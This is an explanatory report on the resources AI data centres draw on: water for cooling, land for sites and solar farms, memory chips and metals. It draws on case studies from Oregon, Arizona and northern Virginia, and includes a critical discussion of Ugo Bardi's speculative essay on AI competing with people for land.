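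Power stations use water too. Coal, nuclear and many gas plants make steam to drive turbines and then have to cool it. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity must get rid of two kilowatt-hours of heat for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it produces, which can evaporate at most about 3 litres of water. Wind and solar farms use almost none. Power stations mostly use water that is unfit to drink, and it often comes from a different river basin than the data centre's water.

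### National and world estimates

The usual starting point is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that data centres consumed 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023. Latitude Media reports that consumption at power stations was about 12 times as large. Water Politics' *Water, Water Everywhere…?* notes that on-site consumption should at least double by 2028. Han and colleagues project on-site use in 2030 by assuming that operators will need as much water per kilowatt-hour as they did in 2024.

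| Billions of litres a year, United States | Consumed on site | Withdrawn on site | Consumed for electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shehabi and colleagues, 2023 | 66 | no figure | about 800 |
| Han and colleagues, 2030 | 230–420 | 300–570 | no figure |

If operators use 10 percent less water per kilowatt-hour each year, the 2030 figures could fall by half. The laboratory's latest *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) covers electricity and projects 649 terawatt-hours for 2030. At today's average of about half a litre per kilowatt-hour, data centers would consume roughly 320 billion litres on site, in the middle of Han and colleagues' range.

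The estimate of 800 billion litres is less certain. Data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, so the estimate works out to 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, more than even a nuclear plant can evaporate. The figure is that high because it includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, as ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) points out. Many reservoirs also store water for farms and towns, so it is a matter of judgement how much of that loss to count against electricity.

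Irrigation uses far more water than data centres use on site. American data centres withdrew roughly 90 billion litres in 2023, less than American farms withdraw for irrigation in a single day. Han and colleagues expect that by 2030 data centres will account for 0.6 to 1.1 percent of the water that public systems withdraw and 4 to 7 percent of the water that those systems' users consume.

Estimates of the world total are even rougher. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so if they lost half a litre of water per kilowatt-hour, they would have evaporated about 240 billion litres on site. The actual rate depends on climate and equipment, which differ widely. The locations of data centres are better known. Tom's Guide's *1 in 4 data centers sits in a water-stressed area* describes a study of 9,347 data centres. About a quarter of them were in places where demand for water would exceed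 supply for at least one month a year.

### Exaggerated totals and local peaks

Some widely repeated figures for AI's water use are too high. Marketplace's *A simple AI query uses a bottle of water* (2026) bases its headline on an estimate by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, for a 100-word email. At about 5 litres per kilowatt-hour, counting both the data centre and the power station, a half-litre bottle corresponds to 0.1 kilowatt-hours, enough to run an Nvidia H100, with its share of the server and cooling, for about four minutes. The chip can generate a short email in seconds and usually serves many users at once, so a bottle is far too much for a simple query, although a long task can use more. Sarah Porter, who directs a water policy centre at Arizona State University, told KJZZ's *Arizona data centers drive up water demand* (2026) that such estimates make people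 think but are not accurate.

Regional totals can be even less accurate. The Stanford publication *& the West* repeats a claim that nearly 60 data centres in Phoenix need 670 million litres a day. Evaporating three quarters of that would take about 14 gigawatts of heat, a quarter of the average power of all the world's data centres. Amir's *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (2026) gives a headline figure of 10.4 million acre-feet, or nearly 13 trillion litres. Removing the heat from every US data centre by evaporation would have taken only about 290 billion litres in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *AI's water strain includes surging demand from electricity use* (2026) cites an upper estimate from the environmental group Ceres of 15 trillion litres a year for electricity alone. Power stations that pass river water through once and return it can withdraw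 that much, but they cannot consume that much.

Even when corrected, these totals do not show whether a town has enough water. Han and colleagues stress that there is no national reservoir for data centres to draw on, and that pipes and treatment works must meet demand on the hottest day of the year. On its peak day, a data centre typically uses 3 to 10 times its daily average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for all other users combined. One site planned in Wisconsin would average about 87,000 litres a day but has asked for 2.6 million, because its use of water for cooling would be concentrated in at most 480 hours a year.

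A 100-megawatt data centre with evaporative cooling generally needs 2 to 9 million litres of water on a peak day, which small utilities rarely have to spare. In the most recent national survey, from 2006, the average system serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had about 3 million litres of spare daily capacity. When a developer asked Newton County, Georgia, for about 23 million litres a day, an official replied, "we just don't have the water." The county expects water rates to rise by 33 percent over two years unless it finds outside money. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) compares ten American sites and finds that in Lebanon, Indiana, cooling demand on the peak day would exceed all the water the local utility can deliver.

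AI companies could afford to expand these systems. Han and colleagues value the new capacity that data centres will need by 2030 at around $10 billion, or $58 billion at most, and Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts American spending on data centres at $700 billion in 2026 alone. Time is a bigger constraint than money, because finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years.

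### Google and The Dalles

The Dalles, a city of about 16,200 people in the dry country east of Oregon's Cascade mountains, has had data centres since Google opened one there in 2006. Google used 12 percent of the city's water in 2012 and a third in 2024, according to *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, 2026). Between those years, Google's annual use rose from 394 million litres to 1.64 billion, while the population grew by about 12 percent. In 2025 Google used 2.08 billion litres, or 40 percent of the city's water, according to figures cited in *How One Candidate 'Stepped In It' With Trade Unions* (Mesh, 2026). In Hillsboro, on the wetter side of the mountains, data centres used only 1.76 percent of the city's water that year, according to *Data Center Water Use in Hillsboro* (City of Hillsboro, 2026).

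Published figures for Google's water use in The Dalles, Oregon, can seem to conflict. For 2021, WaterWatch of Oregon's *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show* gives 1.34 billion litres, while Google reported consuming 1.04 billion. Google's figure is lower probably because it counts only water consumed, while the other counts all water withdrawn.

The city holds the water rights and supplies Google under a contract. About 80 percent of the city's supply comes from the Dog River on Mount Hood and the rest from wells. Groundwater was so short in 1959, the year after an aluminium smelter opened, that the state declared a critical groundwater area, and levels recovered only after the smelter closed in 2000. Google bought the smelter's land in 2016, along with its right to pump groundwater. In 2021 it transferred part of that right to the city and agreed to pay $28.5 million for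 wells, tanks and pumps. The city guaranteed Google a certain amount of water each year, and Google also received large tax reductions.

Residents of The Dalles face higher water bills more than water shortages. The city's water plan forecasts that household rates will rise by 99 percent by 2036. Ehrlich (2026) gives this figure in *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate*, correcting the 7 percent in her first report. The city plans about $260 million of improvements over 20 years, and revenue from Google should cover almost a quarter. Some of that work would be needed even without Google, so the forecast does not measure the data centres' effect on rates.

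Fish may have more to lose, because The Dalles, Oregon, wants to enlarge its reservoir from 1.1 billion litres to 3.7 billion. Environmental groups fear that this will take more cold water from a river system on which threatened salmon depend. Officials say that the plan dates from 1991 and that the city needs it for its own growth. But in 2020 they told the US Forest Service that existing capacity would last at least another ten years, and they commissioned new studies the next year, when Google proposed two more buildings. *Action Needed to Stop the HR 655 Mt. Hood Land Grab* (Hough, 2026) reports that a bill to give the city the forest land around the reservoir passed the House of Representatives in December 2025 but had not become law by late September 2026. The city once sued to keep Google's water use secret, a decision that the mayor says "is coming back to haunt us today" (Uplift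 Local, *Trust Issues Rise to the Surface in The Dalles Water Dispute*, 2026).

Since 2024, Phoenix has required anyone who wants more than about 950,000 litres of water a day to apply to its water department before connecting. The department's director can refuse any project that threatens the city's supply, which protects households much as a reserved share does. But the review covers only water used on site, according to the Los Angeles Times, so a developer can pass it by choosing a cooling system that uses less water on site but more electricity.

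### Cooling with less water

A data centre with "closed-loop" cooling may still evaporate water. Air or a liquid first carries heat away from the chips, and the building then releases that heat outdoors. "Closed-loop" describes only the first stage, in which a liquid can circulate for years with almost no loss. One closed-loop data centre under construction in Indiana has secured 30 million litres of water a day to evaporate in the hottest weather, and it may not reach full capacity until that supply arrives in 2031. The closed loop itself saves electricity. Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that cooling adds about 30 percent to a data centre's power draw when air cools the chips and about 10 percent when liquid does.

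Dry cooling releases heat through large radiators with fans. It needs no water, but on hot days the outside air may be too warm, so the site also needs refrigeration. In Nevada, one company's mainly dry-cooled site used 6 to 10 percent more electricity per unit of computing over the year than its evaporative site, and the gap is wider in summer. Companies report that evaporative cooling can cut a site's power demand by 25 to 35 percent, especially at the summer peak, so a dry-cooled site drawing 1 gigawatt might need only 650 to 750 megawatts with water. The upper end of that range looks high for an efficient site, because the saving can't exceed the power used for cooling.

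Dry cooling also moves some of the water use to power stations. A 2025 study found that in Phoenix, air-cooled chillers can indirectly consume more than 2.5 times as much water as water-cooled ones. Dry cooling still usually saves water overall. If it takes 10 percent more electricity and the power station evaporates 3 litres per kilowatt-hour, it adds 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour there and saves up to 1.5 on site.

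Reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater, evaporates as well as drinking water does. Treating it takes far less energy than cooling without water. Even desalinating seawater, one of the most energy-intensive ways to get fresh water, takes roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres. For a cooling tower that withdraws 2 litres to remove a kilowatt-hour of heat, desalination would add 0.007 kilowatt-hours, or 0.7 percent of the heat removed. The obstacles to using reclaimed water are pipes, distance and prior claims, since a farm or a river downstream may already depend on the wastewater.

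*The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (Korecki and Carissimo, 2026) likens data centres to organisms that compete with people and animals for water and energy. The comparison is weaker for water, because data centres have substitutes for it and people do not. These substitutes also limit what an operator will pay for water. Suppose dry cooling takes 8 percent more electricity and saves 1.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, saving that water costs about 0.6 cents, or roughly $4 per thousand litres, which is close to what many American households pay for water and sewerage together. If water cost more than that, an operator would save money by switching to dry cooling, apart from the cost of new equipment. It therefore has much less reason to outbid households for water than for electricity.

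A shortage of cooling water can raise electricity demand, depending on what data centres use instead. Reclaimed water adds little to demand, but dry cooling adds a good deal, mostly in hot weather. Water limits have probably already raised electricity demand in northern Virginia, where many data centres use dry cooling. Han and colleagues attribute their use of it partly to limits on what the local utility, Loudoun Water, could supply. The extra electricity comes from PJM's grid, on the same summer afternoons that determine how much capacity households have to pay for.

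## Land: server sites, solar farms and food

Data centres themselves occupy little land. Virginia has around 340 of them on just over 7,200 acres (29 square kilometres), drawing about 5.05 gigawatts, according to Bisnow, a property news service. That is about 1,400 acres (6 square kilometres) per gigawatt. The power figure is probably out of date, because Piedmont Environmental Council's *Data Centers in Loudoun* puts demand in Loudoun County alone at 5.33 gigawatts in 2025. Loudoun's data centres cover less than 3 percent of the county but bring in 38 percent of its general fund revenue, according to a county presentation, Rizer's *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (2025).

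### What buyers pay in northern Virginia

Land suitable for data centres has become extremely expensive. The examples below come from *A Data Center Developer Paid $375M for an Industrial Park in Virginia* (Cornfield, 2026), *Chuck Kuhn Expands Data Center Empire, $100M at a Time* (Trombola, 2026), *Starwood Pays $4M an Acre to Build Data Centers in Fairfax County* (Commercial Observer, 2026), *Amazon Pays $427M for 122-Acre NoVA Campus* (Commercial Observer, 2026) and *Blue Owl Buys 71 Acres in Virginia to Build Another Data Center* (Cornfield, 2026).

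| Site | Acres | Price | Per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial park with seven buildings, Ashburn | 40 | $375 million | $9.4 million |
| Land assembled by an investor, Leesburg | 97 | $615 million | $6.3 million |
| Part of a police training campus, Chantilly (sale agreed, not final) | 42 | $167 million | $4.0 million |
| George Washington University campus, Ashburn | 122 | $427 million | $3.5 million |
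| Technology-park land, Culpeper | 71 | $66 million | $0.9 million |

The investor in Leesburg had paid $57 million for his 97 acres in 2021, so the price rose almost elevenfold in four years. Amazon paid the university about four times the assessed value of its campus.

Housing has lost land in the same way. The homebuilder Toll Brothers planned about 1,300 apartments and townhouses on a site in Ashburn but sold the land to a data-centre investor. Its chief executive called the bid "an offer that we couldn't refuse", according to Data Center Dynamics' *JK Land Holdings buys 108 acres for data center development in Ashburn*. At the planned density of about 12 homes an acre, land alone would cost about $330,000 per home at $4 million an acre, compared with about $49,000 at the 2021 price of the Leesburg site.

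People who already own homes can gain by selling to data center developers. One developer offered $4.4 million an acre for a 130-acre neighbourhood of about 150 houses, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Data Center Developer Offers Ashburn Homeowners $4.4 Million Per Acre*. That is about $3.8 million per house in Loudoun County, where the average home is assessed at $735,800. Tenants and future buyers would receive none of it. According to Data Center Frontier's *The Future of Property Values and Power in Virginia's Loudoun County*, the county has begun to buy land for affordable housing, which reserves a small share of land for that use.

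Data-centre companies can pay such prices because land is a small part of their costs. The buyer of the industrial park expects to install more than 300 megawatts there eventually, so the site cost at most $1.25 million per megawatt. At the earlier figures of $40,000 and 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, the machines and building cost about $29 million per megawatt.

A shortage of land near power lines and fibre limits data centre construction in Loudoun County, Virginia, but developers can build elsewhere. One developer told Virginia Business that nobody can find 500 developable acres in the county any more. Virginia's legislative auditor expects the shortage of good sites to push data centres closer to homes, FFXnow reports.

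### The Prince William Digital Gateway

In neighbouring Prince William County, voters and courts stopped a project that developers could easily have paid for. In late 2020, landowners near the Civil War battlefield at Manassas approached members of the county board about selling to data-centre developers. Their proposal grew into the Digital Gateway, a plan for 37 buildings on about 2,100 acres, which would have been the largest data-centre campus in the world. The board changed the county's long-term plan to allow it in November 2022, and voted four to three to rezone the land in December 2023 after a 27-hour hearing.

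A homeowners' association, a battlefield trust and residents sued. A circuit judge voided the rezonings in August 2025 because the county had not given proper public notice, and the Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously upheld her decision on 31 March 2026. The county and one of the two developers, Compass, gave up in April. The other developer, QTS, withdrew its appeal to the Virginia Supreme Court on 2 July and ended the project, according to Potomac Local's *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

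The courts ruled on procedure and did not decide whether the land was suitable. The association's president said the county could simply have advertised the hearing again (WTOP, *Prince William Co. withdraws from Digital Gateway lawsuit, reversing course from 2023*, 2026). But by 2026 the board's majority had changed. Five days after QTS withdrew, the new board unanimously rejected another proposal covering nearly 2,000 acres (WTOP, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*, 2026).

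The decision cost Prince William potential tax revenue. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026) reports that the county expects about $550 million in data-centre taxes in its 2027 budget, compared with about $65 million in 2020. Landowners who wanted to sell also lost, because most of their contracts depended on the outcome of the lawsuits. The 2022 change to the county's plan remains in force, so a future board could consider data centres there again.

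### Land for the power supply

A data centre that runs on solar power needs far more land for panels than for servers. Suppose it draws a constant 1 gigawatt. A solar farm in a good location has a capacity factor of about 25 percent, meaning that over a year it produces a quarter of what it would if it ran at full output all the time. At 6 acres per megawatt, the land required is

1 gigawatt ÷ 0.25 = 4 gigawatts of solar capacity

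4,000 megawatts × 6 acres = 24,000 acres, or about 97 square kilometres

That is 17 times the land that Virginia's data centres occupy per gigawatt. Measurements of real plants give a similar result. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that, as of 2019, American solar farms whose panels follow the sun typically produced about 394 megawatt-hours per acre a year. At that rate, supplying a constant gigawatt, or 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, would take about 22,000 acres (90 square kilometres).

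Both figures are somewhat low for a data centre that runs only on solar power, because batteries lose around a tenth of the energy that passes through them and a farm sized for average output falls short in winter. In a cloudier place with a capacity factor of 15 percent, the area rises to about 160 square kilometres, though more efficient panels would reduce it.

According to All Virginia News, a conservation group told Northern Virginia Magazine that the Digital Gateway would have needed 3 to 6 gigawatts of power. Augusta Free Press' *Data center developer drops appeal in Manassas National Battlefield Park case* gives 9 gigawatts. Meeting even the lower estimate with solar farms would have taken 72,000 to 144,000 acres, between a third and two thirds of Prince William County.

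Nuclear and gas plants need much less land than solar farms. A nuclear plant that produces a gigawatt occupies a few square kilometres, and a gas plant with the same output occupies less than one, although the mines, wells and pipelines that supply their fuel take up additional land. Competition for land therefore depends on how AI companies get their electricity. In Virginia today, they get most of it from the grid, which relies largely on gas and nuclear plants.

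Developers can build solar farms in deserts instead of on farmland. Deserts receive more sun than most farming regions, so the same gigawatt might take 80 square kilometres of desert, where few crops would have grown. The obstacles are long power lines, dust on the panels and damage to wildlife. Developers can also build data centres in deserts, since training an AI model doesn't require a site near its users. Rizer expects training to concentrate on very large campuses with abundant power, while the systems that answer users' requests stay closer to cities.

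### Solar farms and farmland

The US Department of Agriculture estimated that solar farms and wind turbines occupied about 424,000 acres of rural land in 2020, less than 0.05 percent of the country's farmland. Solar capacity has since grown several times, but even 150 gigawatts at 6 acres per megawatt would cover only 0.1 percent of farmland. Housing and other development have taken far more. The American Farmland Trust, a conservation group, counted 11 million acres of farmland that they took or broke up between 2001 and 2016, about 730,000 acres a year.

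Some areas lose much more farmland than the national average, because solar developers look for flat, open land near power lines, and much of that land is good for crops. Tenant farmers, who work about 40 percent of American farmland, are particularly exposed because the owner can end their lease and rent the land to a solar developer instead.

AI companies could outbid most farmers for land. American cropland averages roughly $6,000 an acre, so the 24,000 acres for a 1-gigawatt data centre would cost about $144 million, or half a percent of the $29 billion for its machines and buildings. Even at $120,000 an acre, the land would cost only a tenth as much as the machines and buildings. Some farmers have refused offers that high for data-centre sites, according to GlobeSt's *Some farmers are rejecting massive data center buyouts* (2026). They can refuse because they own their land, but farmers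 who rent don't have that protection.

Land used for solar panels can still produce food. Sheep can graze between ordinary panels, and farmers can grow crops under raised ones. In a trial by the Fraunhofer Institute at Heggelbach in southern Germany, wheat and potato yields under panels were almost a fifth lower than in open fields in 2017, but slightly higher in the hot, dry summer of 2018. In Arizona, Greg Barron-Gafford and colleagues reported in 2019 that shade from panels doubled the yield of cherry tomatoes and tripled that of a local chilli pepper. Shade helps most where heat and drought limit crop growth. Raised panels cost more than ordinary ones, and large harvesters need wide gaps between the supports, so these results don't show that panels could be added as easily to the world's grain fields.

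### When land would limit both people and AI

The world has about 48 million square kilometres of farmland. Roughly 16 million of it is cropland, and the rest is mostly pasture. The table shows the solar calculation for larger amounts of computing.

| Average demand | Area of solar farms | Share of all farmland | Share of cropland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 gigawatts (all data centres in 2025) | 5,300 km² | 0.01% | 0.03% |
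| 1 terawatt | 97,000 km² | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 10 terawatts | 970,000 km² | 2% | 6% |
| 100 terawatts | 9.7 million km² | 20% | 61% |

Even if data centres used 1 terawatt of power, about 18 times what they use now, there would be no worldwide shortage of land. American farmers grow maize for ethanol, a motor fuel, on about 30 million acres. Solar panels on that land could supply 1.25 terawatts, although livestock would lose the feed that ethanol refineries produce as a by-product.

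The economists Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated in 2013 that the US ethanol mandate used about 5 percent of the calories in the world's maize, wheat, rice and soybeans and raised their prices by 20 to 30 percent. Solar farms supplying 10 terawatts would take a similar share of the world's cropland if developers built them all there, so they could also make food noticeably more expensive. Land would then limit both how well people eat and how much AI can expand.

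If all power came from solar, land would begin to limit both people and AI somewhere between 10 and 100 terawatts, depending mainly on how much desert was available. The threshold would be much higher if developers used deserts first, since the Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres, nearly enough for 100 terawatts. People currently use about 20 terawatts of energy of all kinds. Nobody can forecast data-centre demand decades ahead, but if it kept growing at 14 percent a year, as the International Energy Agency projects to 2030, it would reach 10 terawatts after about 40 years.

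### Bardi's treeline

Ugo Bardi, an Italian chemist who writes about resource depletion, expects people and AI to end up on different land. His 2026 essay *The Limits to AIs*, written with Anthropic's AI model Claude, starts from Gause's experiments and argues that AI systems will compete with people for land. AI needs solar panels and people need farms, so people could be "paneled out". But trees and grass also compete for sunlight, and grass survives above the treeline, where trees grow poorly. Bardi thinks AI would likewise prefer sunny deserts and then space, leaving people the cloudier and colder regions.

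Bardi's account of the competition fits a self-sustaining AI better than today's systems. He treats model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and training methods as replicators, since developers copy those that work well and discard the others. But copying weights doesn't build solar farms, which depend on investors who stop building when customers stop paying.

Bardi also expects AI to win because it is faster and more efficient than people, but speed of thought doesn't affect R*, which depends on how little of a resource a population can live on. Solar farms do have a clear advantage over cropland, delivering about 10 watts of electricity per square metre, 200 times the roughly 0.05 watts of food energy that people get from the world's cropland. But a self-sustaining AI would have to power its mines and factories as well as its computers, and nobody knows how much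 land that would take.

The assumption that AI would choose solar power is doubtful in the near term. Companies are ordering gas turbines faster than factories can make them, although Bardi considers fossil fuels and uranium too limited and inefficient to interest AI. If AI continued to rely on gas or nuclear power, it would compete less for land.

Deserts are a plausible first choice for solar farms, but panels and people would not divide the land as neatly as Bardi suggests. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people. Many other places suit both, including irrigated valleys in dry countries, and more than two billion people live in drylands of some kind. Places that suit data centres need not be deserts. Korecki and Carissimo argue that data centres are better placed where it is cold as well as sunny, because cold air makes cooling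 easier.

The weakest part of Bardi's argument is its account of where AI would stop expanding. Trees thin out near the treeline because cold keeps them from growing, but solar panels still work far outside the deserts. In Germany, where the capacity factor is about 11 percent, a gigawatt would take roughly 220 square kilometres instead of 97. A panel there still generates as much energy as was used to make it in under two years, and it can last 25 years or more. Bardi concedes that AI could cover the poorer regions too. A self-sustaining AI that had filled the best sites would have a reason to use the next best, as long as each new panel produced more energy than it took to build and maintain.

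Bardi argues that AI would instead put its limited resources into space, where sunlight is stronger and never stops. This could spare farmland only if expanding in orbit stayed cheaper than using more land on Earth. Stronger sunlight alone doesn't guarantee this, because launching and maintaining equipment also costs money. An AI with enough materials might expand in both places.

In Bardi's scenario, people would lose much even if the division held. AI would mine most of the remaining minerals, and people would recycle the ruins of their old cities. The human population would be smaller and might return to farming as its main way of life.

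## Raw materials and chips: the memory shortage and the demand for metals

Bardi expects AI to take most of the remaining minerals, but the shortage already affecting people in 2026 is of memory chips, whose main raw material, silicon, is plentiful. Factories cannot make enough memory for both data centres and consumer electronics, so phones and computers have become more expensive.

Computers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off, while NAND flash stores files and keeps them without power. AI accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the processor and supplies data much faster than ordinary memory.

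### Why memory for AI displaces other memory

Chipmakers produce memory on thin discs of silicon called wafers. HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same production lines, as Jishnu and Ansari (2026) point out, so making more of one means making less of the other. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of DDR5, the standard DRAM in new computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Here's why HBM is coming for your PC's RAM*. HBM chips need extra room for their wide connection to the processor, and one faulty chip can spoil a whole stack. Micron, one of the three big memory makers, gives the same ratio and expects it to rise with later generations of HBM, according to EMSNow's *Micron Reveals Three Culprits Behind Memory Crunch*.

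Suppose all DRAM wafers produce 100 units of ordinary memory, and manufacturers switch a fifth of them to HBM. Because HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte, they make 80 units of ordinary memory and about 7 of HBM. Total output falls by 13 percent, although the factories are as busy as before. An Nvidia H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM, which uses as much wafer capacity as 240 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 30 phones with 8 gigabytes each. Nvidia's later Blackwell Ultra carries up to 288 gigabytes, equivalent to 108 phones.

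The shortage comes from more than HBM, because cloud companies are also buying more ordinary DRAM for the general servers that run AI agents, and more flash drives. The market research firm TrendForce expects the amount of flash in data-centre drives to grow by more than 80 percent in 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Supply agreements and firm AI orders now take up about half of the world's DRAM and flash capacity, according to a forecast by IDC, another market research firm, reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

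### What the extra money bought

In the second quarter of 2026, average prices rose by 47 percent for DRAM and 63 percent for flash memory, according to Mediasat's *IDC прогнозирует рост средней цены смартфона в 2027 году до 682 долларов* (2026). Prices then rose more slowly. TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by another 13 to 18 percent in the third quarter and forecast a rise of 10 to 15 percent for the fourth.

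DRAM makers' revenue in the third quarter was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, but they shipped only about 4 percent more memory, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high as the year before (4.69 divided by 1.04). Buyers in PJM's capacity auctions also paid far more for almost the same quantity. SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, kept 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter as operating profit.

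Long-term contracts protect some buyers. The large American cloud companies have signed multi-year agreements, and price caps in such contracts cover nearly half of all DRAM purchases, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Where these contracts are with data-centre companies, they set supply aside for computing and leave other buyers to compete for the rest.

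Memory also limits AI. TrendForce expects the big cloud companies to spend 47 percent of their capital budgets on memory in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while the budgets themselves grow by half (*Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%*, 2026). Spending on processors, buildings and everything else would then fall by 9 percent, from 53 percent of the 2026 budget to the equivalent of 48 percent. The forecast depends on memory prices staying very high, but it suggests that cheaper memory would let both phone makers and AI companies expand.

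### Fewer cheap phones

Smartphone shipments fell a record 22 percent from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). The table combines figures from IDC's December forecast as reported by Gangwar and Mediasat. Some 2025 values are calculated from the percentage changes.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
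| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average price of a phone | about $455 | $586 | $682 |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| Computers shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Shipments of phones under $200 would fall by 353 million between 2025 and 2027, while shipments of phones costing $200 or more would rise slightly, from about 737 million to 773 million. Part of this shift comes from price increases that move phones into the higher group, since a phone that used to cost $180 may now cost $230. But buyers of the cheapest phones still lose most, as poorer households would in an open auction for electricity. Apple's shipments would fall by 2.8 percent in 2027, while shipments of Android phones, which include most cheap models, would fall by 15.8 percent.

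Other forecasters expect a milder decline. For every 100 phones shipped in 2025, Counterpoint expects 81 in 2027 and 86 in 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026). IDC's figures are equivalent to 75 and 77. Forecasts have generally worsened over the year, and IDC cut its estimate for 2027 by 72 million phones between August and December.

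People who already own a phone can keep it longer instead of buying a new one, so a fall in sales does not leave an equal number of people without a phone. At IDC's 2027 level of sales, each phone would have to last about a third longer than before to keep the same number in use. Gartner, a research company, expected consumers to keep their computers 20 percent longer by the end of 2026. But people buying their first phone have no old one to keep, and in many poor countries people also use phones to receive wages and pay bills.

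### How long the shortage could last

SK Hynix says the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028. Altium's *How AI Broke the Memory Market* reports that Micron, which announced in December 2025 that it would exit consumer memory, expects no real improvement for consumers until about 2028.

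In March 2026 Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said that the supply of wafers was more than 20 percent below demand and that adding more takes at least four to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. Samsung expects to open its next large DRAM factory by 2028, and Micron expects the first output from a new HBM plant in Hiroshima that year. Nearly all the new investment is going into HBM, which earns the highest margins, so new factories may not lower phone prices.

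Chipmakers once cut the cost of memory mainly by fitting more of it onto each wafer, but SemiAnalysis explains that those gains have slowed, so prices now depend more on how many factories companies build. Memory shortages have long been followed by gluts, because companies order factories when prices are high and the factories open years later, when demand may have changed.

Whether another glut follows depends mostly on AI spending. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, sees no sign of oversupply and expects any future downturn to be gradual, according to 钛媒体's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年*. But by late October the company's shares had lost just over half their value since the middle of the year, partly because investors feared that AI companies would spend less. Kwak knows his order book better than outsiders do, but a memory maker also benefits when customers expect a long shortage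 and sign long contracts. A sharp fall in AI spending could make memory cheap again well before 2030, though existing contracts would delay the effect on other buyers.

### Metals that few countries refine

A second kind of scarcity arises when a few countries control refining. Data centres use gallium in the lasers of optical links and in efficient power supplies. The world mines roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, each year. At about 50 grams of gallium per tonne, that ore contains over 20,000 tonnes, yet refiners produce less than 1,000. China produces nearly all of it, because few aluminium producers elsewhere have found it worthwhile to extract the gallium.

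China also refines more than half of the world's germanium, which is used in fibre-optic cable, and about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and disk drives. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, banned their export to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. After China extended licensing to several rare earths in April 2025, a shortage of magnets forced Ford to stop production at a factory in Chicago for a week.

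Restricting exports blocks access to a resource, so it is interference and not exploitation. But the conflict is between states, and a shortage of gallium or magnets hurts American data-centre builders as well as American car buyers. The remedy is again to build, this time refineries. Private investors hesitate because Chinese producers can make a new plant unprofitable by lowering their prices, so governments have begun to fund some plants or guarantee prices for their output.

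AI still adds to demand for metals. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres in 2030 would need about a tenth of the gallium and about 2 percent of the copper that the world was using when it made the estimate.

### How much copper a data centre contains

The bars that carry power inside the racks of a 1-gigawatt data centre need about 200 tonnes of copper, based on Nvidia's figure of 200 kilograms per megawatt. The same Nvidia document, published in 2025, also put the total at up to 500,000 tonnes, which is 2,500 times too high. That would be nearly 2 percent of annual world copper demand, which is about 28 million tonnes. Hackaday's *Size (and Units) Really Do Matter* suggests that someone rounded the correct weight, about 440,000 pounds, up to half a million pounds and then wrote tons instead.

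A whole data centre contains much more copper than its racks, in transformers, cables and cooling equipment. A common estimate goes back to a Microsoft data centre near Chicago that opened in 2009. The Copper Development Association, an industry group, reported that it contained 2,177 tonnes of copper. Dividing by a capacity of about 80 megawatts gives

2,177 ÷ 80 = 27 tonnes per megawatt

This is one old building, and designs have changed, but the figure gives a sense of scale. If data-centre electricity use rises from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 945 in 2030, average demand grows by about 52 gigawatts. If sites draw 70 percent of their maximum on average, operators would need about 75 gigawatts of new capacity. At 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, that takes 2 million tonnes over five years, or 0.4 million a year, which is about 1.4 percent of world demand and close to the agency's estimate.

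| Use | Rough amount of copper per year |
|---|---|
| Buildings, including housing | 7 million tonnes |
| Electricity grids | 5 million tonnes |
| Extra copper in electric cars, compared with petrol cars | 1 million tonnes |
| New data centres, 2025–2030 | 0.4 million tonnes |

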